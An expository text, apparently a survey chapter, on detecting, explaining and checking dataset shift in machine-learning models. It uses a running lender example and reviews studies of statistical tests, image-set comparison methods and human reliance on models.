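| Taxi journeys | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Moving home | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
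| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |

Liu and colleagues suspect that the reason is missing features, such as the economic and political conditions that affect incomes and differ between places.

The last row is the most relevant to the lender, whose applicants come from the same market at a later date. Liu and colleagues found covariate shift prominent only in this comparison over time. One comparison is too little evidence for a general rule, and a recession could easily change how credit history relates to repayment. Still, the 87.2% is not enough reason to conclude that most of the lender's loss comes from concept shift.

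The type of shift also affects which model to choose. Liu and colleagues tested 22 algorithms with 200 settings each and checked how well accuracy on the old data predicted accuracy on the new. Accuracy on the old data explained 75% of the variation in the shift from 2010 to 2017, but between 4% and 51% in the five shifts between places. So if repayment behaviour has changed, the lender's most accurate model on D may not be the best choice for D′.

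A fall in accuracy doesn't prove that a better model exists, since the new records may be harder to predict. Liu and colleagues measure relative regret, which is the model's error rate on the new data divided by the lowest error rate that a model of the same type could achieve there, minus 1. If the lender's model is wrong about 17% of new applicants and the best available model would be wrong about 14%, the relative regret is 17/14 − 1 = 21%. Retraining could recover at most 3 of the 8 points of accuracy lost. Relative regret was small in five comparisons between demographic groups that researchers often use as tests. Methods that did well on those tests may therefore have faced only mild changes in P(Y | X).

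The study grew into *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), whose latest revision, from August 2025, covers eight datasets and 172 pairs. Changes in P(Y | X) are still the most common type of shift. The revision also tests distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst case within a range of distributions around D. Across 90,000 configurations, robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of underlying model and its settings mattered more than how the range was defined. The same four researchers did the earlier study, so this one extends its result but does not confirm it independently.

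#### Finding where the relation has changed

Knowing that 89% of a loss comes from concept shift doesn't tell an analyst whose outcomes have changed. Liu and colleagues propose a way to find out:

1. Weight the records to resemble the shared distribution.
2. Train one model on the labelled records from D and another on those from D′.
3. Measure how far the two models' predictions differ for each record.
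4. Train a small decision tree to predict this difference, and read off the leaves where it is largest.

For the lender, the two models would disagree most about applicants with short histories, with one expecting 80% to repay and the other 65%. In the comparison of California and Puerto Rico, the trees identified college-educated people in management, business and education jobs. Liu and colleagues suggest collecting more labels from such a group instead of sampling the whole population. They present this as an illustration and not a rigorous analysis, but it combines the strengths of both views, because the tree describes a difference between the datasets in readable terms and selects it because it matters to prediction.

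### A changed population or a broken pipeline

The calculations so far assume that the records are correct. If the rise in short histories comes instead from the 400 misread files in the earlier example, the inputs look the same but the accuracy is different.

Suppose the model approves 65% of applicants whose records show a short history, including those with misread files. Of the 400 people with misread files, 380 would repay. The model correctly classifies 65% of those 380 and 35% of the other 20, or 254 people. Adding 380 correct predictions for the remaining long histories and 150 for the real short ones gives an accuracy of 78%. Importance weighting would still give an estimate of 83%, because it assumes that everyone recorded with a short history behaves like the old applicants with short histories. Repairing the software would bring accuracy back to 91%, but it would not help if the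 population had changed.

Leest and colleagues showed with real data that making a wrong assumption can be worse than making no assumption. Their model predicted which customers of a music-streaming service would cancel. They simulated a fall in customers' activity, a failed join (a failure to match two tables) that set the recorded activity of half the customers to zero, and a mixture of the two. They estimated the model's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cancelling customers that the model identifies. The table shows the average error of each estimate on a scale from 0 to 1.

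| What changed | Assume no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Optimal transport here matches each new record with an old one, and the new record takes the old one's label. This works when a fault has altered the recorded activity but the customers have not changed. It fails when customers really have become less active, because they are then also more likely to cancel. When both changes occurred together, each method did worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

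#### Reproducing the shift on labelled data

Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce both changes on the old data, for which the labels are known:

1. Use the pipeline's own records, such as whether a join succeeded or when a table was last updated, to identify what has gone wrong.
2. Introduce the same faults into the labelled reference records at the same rate.
3. Weight these records to match the new population, using only features that the faults haven't affected.
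4. Run the model on the altered records and compare its predictions with the known answers.

The lender can estimate how much accuracy repairing one fault would restore by repeating the test without that fault. It would first misread half the long histories in D on purpose, run its model and find an accuracy of 78%. Without the misreading, the accuracy would be 91%, so the estimated gain from the repair is 13 points.

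Leest and colleagues tested this on twelve public datasets from the TableShift collection and on three datasets that change over time, including one of loan defaults. They added six kinds of fault, such as missing values, out-of-date tables and changed units. The next table shows the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when values were missing.

| Method | TableShift | Cancelled subscriptions | Loan defaults |
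|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 3.38 | 13.45 | 6.71 |
| Importance weighting | 2.55 | 4.87 | 1.80 |
| Optimal transport | 5.79 | 6.27 | 1.61 |
| Reproduce the fault only | 2.69 | 12.32 | 5.60 |
| Reproduce the fault and the population change | 1.70 | 2.95 | 1.46 |

Reproducing both changes gave the best estimates in all three columns, although ordinary importance weighting was nearly as good for loans. For the F1 score on the loan data, assuming no change did best, with an error of 2.90 points compared with 3.39. The loan and subscription results suggest that much of the change over time was visible in the inputs, since adding the population weights reduced the error by about three-quarters. This fits the single comparison over time in WhyShift.

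#### Choosing what to repair

Leest and colleagues also followed the subscription model through twelve weeks with five simulated faults and labels that arrived 37 days late. In week 6, the customer-profile join failed for a substantial share of records, but repairing it would have helped little. Correcting a change in how the pipeline classified payment methods would have helped the most. In week 9, correcting the currency units was the most valuable repair, but it appeared slightly harmful in a test that ignored the change in the population. In week 12, updating an out-of-date table would have lowered the F1 score.

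These cases suggest that the size of a difference is a poor guide to its importance. A model-free comparison is still necessary, though, because the method can reproduce only the changes that someone has identified. Leest and colleagues introduced four faults at once and found that the method's estimates got worse as they hid more of the faults from it.

All the faults were simulated, and in the main tests the method's input specified which ones were present. Real failures may be harder to recognise, especially in pipelines with many connected steps. The method also assumes that, among records with the same values on the unaffected features, the other features and outcomes are distributed as before. In week 8, the share of customers who cancelled almost doubled and the model's performance dropped sharply. This would have happened without the simulated faults, and the method missed it.

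The equivalent for the lender would be a sudden rise in defaults. The lender could check the credit bureau's files for errors, correct them and calculate the model's expected accuracy on the new mix of applicants. But it would still need some repayment results to check that figure.

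## Whether the reported differences are real and complete

Reproducing a shift on old records helps only if the lender has identified the right changes. Any of the methods described so far can report a difference that arose by chance, or miss a real one. Babbar and colleagues point out that researchers have several criteria for judging explanations of single predictions, but no agreed measure of quality for dataset-level explanations. The lender can still run four tests:

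- Split one dataset at random and check whether the method still reports a difference.
- Plant a known difference and check whether the method finds it.
- Remove the reported difference and check whether a newly trained dataset classifier does worse.
- Repeat the analysis on resampled data and check whether the explanation stays the same.

### Splitting one dataset at random

The lender could shuffle its 1,000 old statements, split them into two sets of 500, and run its whole method on them, including any search for attributes. Both sets come from the same distribution, so any difference the method reports is a false finding. Repeating this with 100 different splits shows how often the method produces a false finding.

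This test would miss some errors. For example, if the judge model misreads the old statements more often than the new ones, both halves of D contain the same misreadings. The split should keep related records together. If each patient has several mammograms, splitting by image puts the same patients in both halves and makes the halves more alike than two separate groups of patients would be.

The size of the false differences follows from ordinary sampling error. If an attribute has the same true rate, p, in two sets of n texts each, the standard error of the measured difference is

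SE = √(2p(1 − p)/n)

With 500 texts per set and a rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the two sets' rates is 3.2 percentage points. Chance alone therefore moves the difference by up to about 6 points either way in 95% of cases. With a rate of 10%, it moves the difference by up to just under 4 points either way.

If the lender tests 100 attributes at the 5% level and none of them really differs, it should expect about five false differences. If the attributes are independent, the probability of at least one is 99.4%. The largest of the 100 differences would typically be about 8.5 points, so an analyst who reported only the largest would almost always have a statistically significant difference to report.

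### Correcting for many tests

The Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold for each of the 100 attributes from 0.05 to 0.0005. With 500 texts per set and rates near 50%, a difference must then reach 11 points to pass. This makes false findings rare, but it also causes the test to miss more real differences. A true difference of 10 points would pass the uncorrected test almost 90% of the time and the corrected one less than 40% of the time.

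The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, instead of the chance of any false finding. The analyst chooses a limit q for that share, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most q × k/m, and reports the first k attributes. With q at 5% and 100 attributes, the thresholds are 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015 and so on. If the smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0008 and 0.0014 and no later one meets its threshold, the analyst reports three differences, compared with one under Bonferroni.

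A permutation test suits attributes that overlap, such as "mentions a debt" and "mentions a loan". The software shuffles the dataset labels thousands of times and records the largest difference across all attributes after each shuffle. The analyst then reports only the differences in the real data that exceed 95% of these maximums.

All three corrections require knowing which attributes the analyst tested. A language model that reads the statements and writes ten descriptions has chosen them from an unknown number of possibilities. The safer approach is to search one part of the data and test the resulting descriptions on the rest. This also corrects the largest differences found in the search, which tend to be overestimates.

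Holding out data can lower the difference needed for significance, even when the number of candidates is known. With 500 texts per set, a Bonferroni correction for an autoencoder's 65,536 features would require a difference of nearly 16 percentage points for a feature present in about half the texts. If the lender instead searched half the texts and tested ten descriptions on the other half, it would need less than 13 points for an equally common description, even with only 250 texts per set in the test.

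In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) measured how well such checks work. They look for properties that are more common in questions a language model answers wrongly, such as needing three table lookups instead of one. Their method, JANUS, shuffles each property's labels to create "decoys" and selects properties whose error differences are large compared with the decoys'. A selected property must then show a difference of at least 10 points, in the same direction, on held-out questions. To measure false findings, they shuffled the errors 50,000 times, which removed any real link to the properties. The table shows how often each method still selected at least one property.

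| Questions | Benjamini–Hochberg | After held-out check | JANUS | After held-out check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled set | 5.4% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 8.5% |

The held-out check removed most false findings in every case. JANUS did worst on LongBench v2 because it had 41 properties and only 100 decoys, so a single property could pass by having a larger difference than every decoy. When no property truly differs, the largest of the 141 differences belongs to one of the 41 properties about 29% of the time, close to the measured 23%. With 1,000 decoys, the rate fell to about 10%.

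With so little data, this protection also made JANUS likely to miss real differences. With 55 to 80 questions in each part, it confirmed a planted difference of 15 points in fewer than 10% of simulations. Even in the two more favourable set-ups, the difference had to be about 36 points for JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time. A lender with samples of this size could conclude very little if JANUS reported no differences.

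### Planting a difference in sets of images

Image collections suit this test because researchers can assemble two sets that differ in one known way. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang et al., 2023) introduced a method, VisDiff, and a benchmark of 187 pairs of image sets. VisDiff works like the propose-and-verify methods for text. It samples 20 images from each set, captions them, and has GPT-4 propose ten differences between the captions. It repeats this for three rounds, then uses the image model CLIP to score how well each proposal fits each image. VisDiff drops proposals that fail a significance test at the 5% level and ranks the rest by AUC.

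VisDiff's top description scored 61% on the 50 hardest pairs of image sets, such as people practising yoga and people meditating in the mountains, and the best of its top five scored 80%. On the 50 easiest pairs, the scores were 88% and 99%. Partial matches earned half marks. GPT-4 wrote the differences used for most of the benchmark, and it also proposed VisDiff's descriptions and graded them. People who looked at the images agreed that 96% of the intended differences were correct, but had written the same difference themselves only 76% of the time.

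Dunlap and colleagues also swapped images between the sets to make the differences less complete. If 30% of each set is swapped, an attribute that was in every image of one set and none of the other is then in 70% of the first set and 30% of the second. That 40-point gap is the same size as the rise in short credit histories. On the hard pairs, swapping lowered the top-description score from 63% to 49%.

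Swapping half the images between the two datasets removed the difference between them, and the score fell almost to zero. This doesn't show that VisDiff reported no false differences, because the score counts only matches with the original difference. A program that reported some other, false difference would also score zero. If none of VisDiff's 30 proposals were true, about one would still pass the significance test on average, and perhaps more, because VisDiff tests the proposals partly on the images that suggested them.

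In *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to road traffic. Their benchmark has 320 pairs of image sets, each showing one kind of object, such as pedestrians or cars. For images from driving datasets, they cut out each object because a whole street scene contains too much to compare at once. They tested newer models in the propose-and-rank design and in a one-step design that gives a single model 100 images from each set. The table shows the scores for the top description.

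| Method | Images from web searches | Driving images sorted by human labels | Driving images sorted by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose from images, then rank | 73% | 56% | 64% |
| Propose from captions, then rank | 70% | 60% | 63% |
| One step | 64% | 53% | 49% |

Driving images are often small, blurred or dark, and some of the labelled differences are subtle, such as the one between a parked car and a stopped car with a driver inside. The last column may favour the ranking methods, because CLIP selected the images and a similar model ranks the proposals. The judge model's grades matched a person's on 80.3% of more than 1,000 descriptions, so a gap of a few points between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

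The one-step method also failed the test with fully mixed sets. After half the images had been swapped between the sets, it still scored 35% for finding the original difference, which no longer existed. Truetsch and colleagues suggest that the model detected two kinds of image in the mixture and wrongly assigned one kind to each set. The rate of false findings is at least 35%, since other wrong answers score nothing. The ranking step removed this error because it averages over all the images in each set.

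### Differences in only a few images

Many important differences affect only a small share of the records. Truetsch and colleagues note that only 42 of the 784,444 vehicles labelled in one driving collection are ambulances. To test such cases, they diluted both sets with similar images from a third set. Scores stayed fairly stable until the added images made up half of each set, then dropped quickly, and no method was reliable for very rare differences. Sampling explains much of this, since three samples of 20 images will often contain no example of a rare attribute.

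*LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines every image before describing any. It compares how strongly each feature of a sparse autoencoder responds in the two datasets. It also trains a classifier on the image embeddings to tell the datasets apart, picks the ten images most typical of each, and has a language model describe how the captions of the two sets differ. The classifier can reveal concepts for which the autoencoder has no feature.

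Their benchmark, Noisy-Diff, uses photographs that share one object, such as a dog. Some of the dogs in one dataset appear with surfboards, and some in the other appear with motorcycles. These planted images make up about 5% to 50% of each dataset. The score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the method's answer and the correct word. It is 1 for identical words and near 0 for unrelated ones.

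| Method | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| VisDiff | 0.30 |
| GSCLIP, adapted to an open vocabulary | 0.47 |
| LatentDiff, autoencoder only | 0.55 |
| LatentDiff, autoencoder and classifier | 0.68 |

VisDiff did worse as the planted images became rarer, while the autoencoder method showed no clear decline. On VisDiff's own hard pairs, where nearly every image differs, the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.52 and 0.55.

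These similarities overstate how often LatentDiff gives a usable answer. When the correct word was "horse", the answer "pasture" scored 0.58, which is above the autoencoder's average. Horses often stand in pastures, so "pasture" may be a real difference, but someone who needed to know about horses would have to guess that they were involved. The exact word was among LatentDiff's top five answers only 23.9% of the time, compared with 12.2% for GSCLIP.

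In a test on more than a million images, Flora and colleagues removed a different category from each half of ImageNet. The search is fast enough for datasets of this size, but the average similarity was 0.41. They count "builder" for buildings and "armor" for protective coverings among the successes, though a user who read "builder" would probably look for people. The autoencoder part also takes the five highest-ranked features for each dataset without a significance test, so it would list ten differences even between two random halves of the same data.

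### Checking a finding without a known answer

On real data, the strongest way to check a reported difference is to test it on the records with a separate method. VisDiff's output suggested that two image classifiers did worse on pictures containing people, so Dunlap and colleagues used an object detector to find such pictures. One classifier correctly classified 67.2% of the pictures with people and 70.0% of the others, which supports the finding but shows that the effect is small.

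Truetsch and colleagues compared pedestrians in Singapore and Boston and found support for all of their top eight descriptions. Five of these were about construction workers or building sites, so they amount to roughly one difference. Some of the support was also indirect. The average temperature is 27.8 °C in Singapore and 11.0 °C in Boston, which makes it plausible that people wear more T-shirts in Singapore but doesn't show that the photographs contain more of them. Counting T-shirts in a sample of photographs from each city would be a better test.

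### Removing the reported difference

If an explanation is right, removing the difference it describes should make the datasets harder to tell apart. Suppose short credit histories and home ownership have both risen from 20% to 60% of a lender's applicants, independently of each other. A dataset classifier using both has an AUC of 0.79. The lender has an explanation that mentions only credit history, so the lender reweights the old records to match the new share of short histories. A newly trained classifier then has an AUC of 0.70, because home ownership still differs. If credit history had been the only difference, the AUC would have fallen to 0.50.

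The classifier must be newly trained, because an old one may rely on a pattern that the repair has reversed, as happened with the rewritten ChatGPT answers. It must also be flexible enough to use any differences that remain. Even then, a small fall in the AUC doesn't prove the explanation wrong. If all the new images have a different file format, a classifier can identify them perfectly however well the analyst has corrected their content. Comparing the result with that of an equally large repair to a randomly chosen attribute would help show whether the explanation identified the right attribute to change.

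### Repeating the analysis

Resampling shows whether an explanation depends on a few particular records. Babbar and colleagues resampled the mammograms and, for influential examples, one of the two datasets. The repetitions must agree if a difference is real, but their agreement is weak evidence that it is.

Bootstrap samples are drawn from the observed data, so they reproduce its chance differences. Suppose the lender tests 100 attributes with no real difference and picks the one with the largest observed gap, 8.5 points. In bootstrap samples, that attribute's gap will vary around 8.5 points and keep its direction more than 99% of the time, so the false finding looks stable. In new statements, or in statements the lender set aside before the search, the gap would be near zero on average. Bootstrap samples also repeat measurement errors, such as those a judge model makes on the old form.

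### Enough to tell the datasets apart

An explanation can be true and stable and still omit most of what changed. Babbar and colleagues acknowledge that their prototypes capture a "sufficient" set of differences but not necessarily all of them. Suppose the lender's new form also prints the date in a different order. A network trained to tell the old statements from the new could classify every one by its date format. Learning about unpaid debts would then hardly reduce its training loss, and its prototypes might show only the change in dates. High accuracy in telling two datasets apart therefore doesn't show that an explanation is complete.

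One way to reduce such omissions is to describe each dataset fully before comparing the two. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) builds a graph of the contents of each image set and gives both graphs to a language model in place of VisDiff's sampled captions. This produced better descriptions in five of six cases, though fine distinctions, such as buttercream and fondant on cupcakes, remained difficult. The test shows that the graphs often contained the one difference the benchmark's designers had planted, but it can't show how many other differences the graphs left out.

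No list can cover every difference, since an analyst can always invent another attribute. An analyst can measure completeness only against a chosen quantity, such as the distance between the datasets or the change in a model's average prediction. The AUC of a classifier trained to tell the datasets apart after the repair gives a rough measure of completeness and doesn't require a list.

### Explaining, repairing and repeating

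Babbar and colleagues doubt that incompleteness is usually a problem, because users can explain a difference, repair it and run the method again to find the next one. This works well for synthetic data. A developer whose artificial speech starts too abruptly can add pauses, generate new recordings and compare them with the human ones again. In the lender's example, the second round would reveal the change in home ownership.

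However, each reweighting makes the data less informative. Giving old applicants with short histories a weight of 3 and the others 0.5 makes 1,000 records about as informative as 500 equally weighted ones. Correcting home ownership in the same way leaves the equivalent of 250, and a third change of this size leaves 125. The margins of error grow with each round, so later differences have to be larger to be detected. Repeated testing also raises the chance of at least one false finding. If the chance is 5% in each round, it reaches 40% over ten rounds unless the lender tightens the threshold.

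Some repairs create new differences, as rewriting the ChatGPT answers did, and others are impossible. For example, if the new applicants include companies and the old ones don't, no reweighting of the old records can make them match the new ones. Babbar and colleagues concede that there may be no technique for removing a given difference.

The loop can also stop too early. Suppose 1% of the new statements come from applicants with forged documents and none of the old ones do. Even a classifier that recognised every forgery would have an AUC of only 0.505, compared with 0.500 for guessing. With 500 statements from each dataset, chance typically moves the AUC by about 0.02, so the lender would conclude that no difference remained. To find a rare difference that could be costly, the lender has to check every new application for it directly.

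## Whether people judge a model better with such explanations

A useful explanation of a shift should help people use the model where it works and only there. Even a faithful and complete explanation can fail to do this if the loan officers who read it go on using the model as before. If they instead read that 60% of applicants now have short credit histories and stop using the model altogether, they lose its 95% accuracy on the other 40%.

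*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) defines overtrust as agreeing with a wrong prediction and undertrust as disagreeing with a correct one. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) calls reliance appropriate when people follow a model where it is more capable than they are and rely on themselves where it is less capable. The lender's model is correct for 75% of short-history applicants. If the loan officers are correct for 80% of them, they should take over these applications. If they are correct for only 70%, the lender should keep using the model, even though its overall accuracy has fallen.

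A simple measure of how well people judge a model is how much more often they accept it when it works than when it fails. If loan officers accept it in 90% of the cases where it works and 60% of those where it fails, the gap is 30 points. A warning that lowers both rates by 20 points makes the officers more cautious but no better at telling the cases apart. An explanation helps them tell the cases apart only if it widens the gap. Ratings of trust or satisfaction don't measure this gap.

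### What researchers have tested

No published experiment appears to have used prototypes, feature importances, text attributes or a transport map to show people how two datasets differ, and then measured this gap. Babbar and colleagues expect that understanding a change will help people make better decisions, but their evidence is case studies that they interpreted themselves. They leave for future work the question of how practitioners would benefit most.

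There is better evidence on whether people notice the differences, which is an earlier step. Olson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data*, asked 60 people to find out how a set of new portraits differed from a training set. A tenth of the 10,000 new portraits had features that the training portraits lacked, such as glasses, smiles and neckties. The participants saw similar training and new images side by side, starting from either one suspicious image or a cluster of images. The software found similar images with either a general image network or a network trained to estimate how unusual each new image was. Fifteen people used each of the four versions, and the table shows how many found each of these three features.

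| Network | Starting point | Glasses | Smiles | Neckties | False differences per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | One image | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1.40 |
| General | Cluster | 4 | 7 | 1 | 1.80 |
| Trained on the shift | One image | 7 | 13 | 4 | 0.53 |
| Trained on the shift | Cluster | 11 | 7 | 1 | 1.47 |

The design of the display made a large difference, but even with the best version, 11 of the 15 people missed the neckties. They had at least ten minutes for each task, and looking at faces takes no special training. A doctor comparing scans or a loan officer reading a table of shares might miss more. The study had no group that looked at the images without the interface, so it shows which version worked best but not how much any of them helped. Participants also never had to decide whether to use a model. Someone could correctly report that the new portraits have more glasses and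 still not know whether a face-recognition model would fail on those portraits.

### How people treat unfamiliar cases

Researchers have studied how people rely on models after a shift since at least 2021, when *You'd Better Stop!* examined covariate shift. The same year, Liu, Lai and Tan ran a study with crowdworkers. They trained models on court records to predict whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release. The training data included only defendants aged 25 or older in one dataset and 26 or older in the other, and the models were about 10 points less accurate on younger defendants. Each participant judged ten defendants in the training age range and ten younger ones.

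Participants agreed with the model less often on the younger defendants, and were also less likely to follow it when it was wrong about them. This suggests that people can sometimes detect a model's mistakes on unfamiliar cases without a comparison of the datasets. But in a third task, where a model trained on longer biographies predicted people's professions, participants agreed with the model more on the unfamiliar short biographies. Since people's response to unfamiliar cases varies with the task even without dataset explanations, an experiment on such explanations would need a group that doesn't receive them.

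Some participants could also change a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed. In the court tasks, they rated the model's help as more useful than people with fixed explanations did, but their decisions were no better. They were more likely to name age and race as important, and made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model. A dataset comparison might have a similar effect. If loan officers learn from it that the new applicants are younger, some may start to count youth against an applicant, although the comparison doesn't show whether young people repay their loans.

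Explanations have also done poorly at helping people detect faulty models. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) showed people image classifiers, some of them deliberately defective, along with maps of the pixels that mattered to each prediction. The participants failed to identify the defective models from the maps and relied mainly on the predictions themselves, which they could check by looking at the pictures. The lender's staff can't check a prediction of repayment this way, so they have less to judge the model by.

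They may fall back on their own opinions instead. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) reports that when people get little feedback on a model's performance, its agreement with their own judgements affects how much they rely on it. The lender's staff will have little feedback for months. If their opinions come from the same past applicants the model was trained on, both may be wrong about the new ones, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

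### Warnings about single cases

A warning can also apply to a single record instead of the whole dataset. Park et al. (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, converted a shift detector's output into a score from 0 to 100 and showed it to people in an online survey about medical decisions. A high score meant the input resembled the training data. Participants trusted results with high scores and disregarded those with low scores.

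This shows that people respond to a clear warning, but their decisions can only be as good as the score. Park et al. scaled it so that 95% of familiar examples scored at least 90. The other 5% score lower even if the model handles them well. The score would also miss the lender's problem, a change in the mix of applicants that only a comparison of whole datasets can reveal. Each new applicant with a short history resembles some of the 200 in the old data, so all 600 could receive high scores while the model's overall accuracy falls from 91% to 83%.

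*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested written explanations of predictions, with two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, in place of human judges. The judges had to decide whether to rely on each prediction, and the right response to unfamiliar data was to flag it as unreliable. Converting the published accuracy figures into acceptance rates gives the following:

| Predictions on | Accepted without explanation | Accepted with explanation |
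|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Unfamiliar data | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Gap | 25.0 points | 13.3 points |

The explanations made the judges more accepting in general, mostly in cases they should have refused. A study that used only familiar data would have reported a small improvement. The result may not apply to people, and the two judges differed greatly. With explanations, the share of unfamiliar cases flagged fell from 55% to 29% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 5% to 1% for GPT-4o.

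### When more information wins more trust

People can react in much the same way. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the American bar exam and that everyone else will pass. Its accuracy of 93.7% sounds impressive but is lower than the 94.8% from predicting that everyone passes. Eighty-three people each reviewed eight candidates, saw the model's prediction for each and gave their own. Everyone saw the candidate's profile and some information about who had made the model. One group also saw accuracy figures. Another saw those figures, charts comparing the candidate with past candidates, and profiles of the three most similar past candidates.

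People who saw all the information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also accepted more of its mistakes and rated it as more trustworthy. None of the 83 participants worked out exactly how the model made its predictions. In the group with the least information, 43% mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either other group.

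The study is relevant to dataset comparisons because they contain material similar to its charts and similar candidates. Agreement was higher only in the group that saw this material, so accuracy figures alone can't explain the effect. The study doesn't separate the effects of the charts, the similar candidates and the amount of information. Correll and colleagues also chose information that was accurate but useless for judging the model's fairness, whereas a good account of a shift should contain something useful. The danger is greatest when the account omits the difference that harms the model. Loan officers might read ten accurate statements about incomes and home ownership and feel that someone had checked the model thoroughly, although none concerned the change causing its errors.

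Telling people about a model's weaknesses has so far had a small effect, though it seems a more direct remedy. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 British adults each assessed 15 predictions of skin cancer. Every prediction came with a score for how closely the image resembled the model's training data. The researchers told one group that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction. Other groups saw examples of confident predictions, uncertain ones, both or neither.

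The group that learned about the weakness rated individual predictions differently from the group that saw no examples, but its ratings of the whole system did not differ reliably after the researchers adjusted for earlier differences between participants. Over the 15 cases, no group's trust came to match the model's performance more closely. Participants barely distinguished between trusting a prediction and thinking it accurate, since the two ratings had a correlation of 0.87.

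Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more than what they had been told. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust and the model's performance, and the introductory information added about 3%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because performance itself differed between the sets, so the gap would vary even if everyone always gave the same rating. For the trust ratings themselves, the figures were 6.4% for the cases and 5.4% for the information. All the measures were ratings on a scale, and no one had to accept or refuse a prediction.

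Experts may instead trust a model too little. In Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues' *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), professional radiologists gave the model's predictions too little weight, and seeing them didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average. A list of differences between datasets could make this worse. It would probably lower trust more often than raise it, because every item is a reason to think the data have changed. For example, a cautious loan officer might reject good predictions because home ownership has risen, even if the model doesn't use home ownership. Marking which differences affect the model would reduce this risk.

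### What people do after an alert

In companies, people who see a drift alert often have other tools besides an explanation. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers for *Operationalizing Machine Learning*. The engineers described retraining their models often on recent data and keeping an older or simpler model to fall back on. Many considered frequent retraining enough to handle gradual drift. The engineers also complained of alert fatigue, because so many alerts required no action.

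An explanation of ordinary drift may not change what engineers do if they already retrain every week. It matters more when retraining would do harm, for instance when the new records are corrupt. A model retrained on the lender's misread files would learn that many people with "short" histories repay, and would then overestimate how likely people with truly short histories are to repay. The engineers' accounts also suggest that an explanation could help them dismiss alerts faster, but nobody seems to have measured how often people would dismiss alerts that needed action.

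Clinicians usually can't retrain a model, so the advice to them is different. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alarm in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the patients and the model was raising false alarms. They advise clinicians to notice when a model's predictions conflict with their own judgement, and to ask whether their patients or their way of working have recently changed. They also advise hospitals to make such concerns easy to report and to tell staff what was done about them.

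This advice depends on the clinician having good reason to disagree, which is plausible for false alarms at the bedside. It works less well for patients the model misses, because no alarm draws attention to them. A dataset comparison could help staff look for missed cases by showing which kinds of patient have become more common. Staff would have this information sooner than outcomes, but it would only give them a reason to check those patients.

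### An explanation compared with 100 labels

Knowing the outcomes for even a small random sample of new records is more useful for estimating a model's accuracy than any explanation of the inputs. Suppose the lender learns the outcomes for 100 randomly chosen new applicants, and the model predicted 90 of them correctly. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for its accuracy on all such applicants is roughly 83% to 94%. Without outcomes or further assumptions, the accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, however good the explanation.

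An interval of 83% to 94% is still wide. It contains the old accuracy of 91%, but also 85%, which might be too low for the lender. Narrowing it to about 3 points either way would take around 400 labels. The lender has to wait for these labels and also risk money to get them, because it can only learn whether a randomly chosen applicant repays by granting the loan, even if the model advises against it.

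An explanation can make an estimate of overall accuracy only slightly more precise for the same number of labels. If the lender expects the model to be 95% accurate for applicants with long histories and 75% accurate for those with short ones, dividing 100 labels between the two groups in the best proportion reduces the standard error only from 3.8 to 3.5 points. Using all 100 labels on short histories, and assuming that the model is still 95% accurate on long ones, reduces it to 2.6 points. But if the explanation has missed a change among applicants with long histories, that estimate will be wrong despite its smaller standard error.

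The gain is much larger for a small group. Suppose a comparison of occupations shows that 50 of the 1,000 new applicants drive for delivery apps, a job that nobody in the old data had. A random sample of 100 would contain about five of them. If the model was right about four of the five, its accuracy on drivers could be from 38% to 96%. If the lender instead got labels for all 50 and the model was right about 40, the range would be 67% to 89%. The narrower range could be enough for the lender to decide that a loan officer should handle the drivers' applications.

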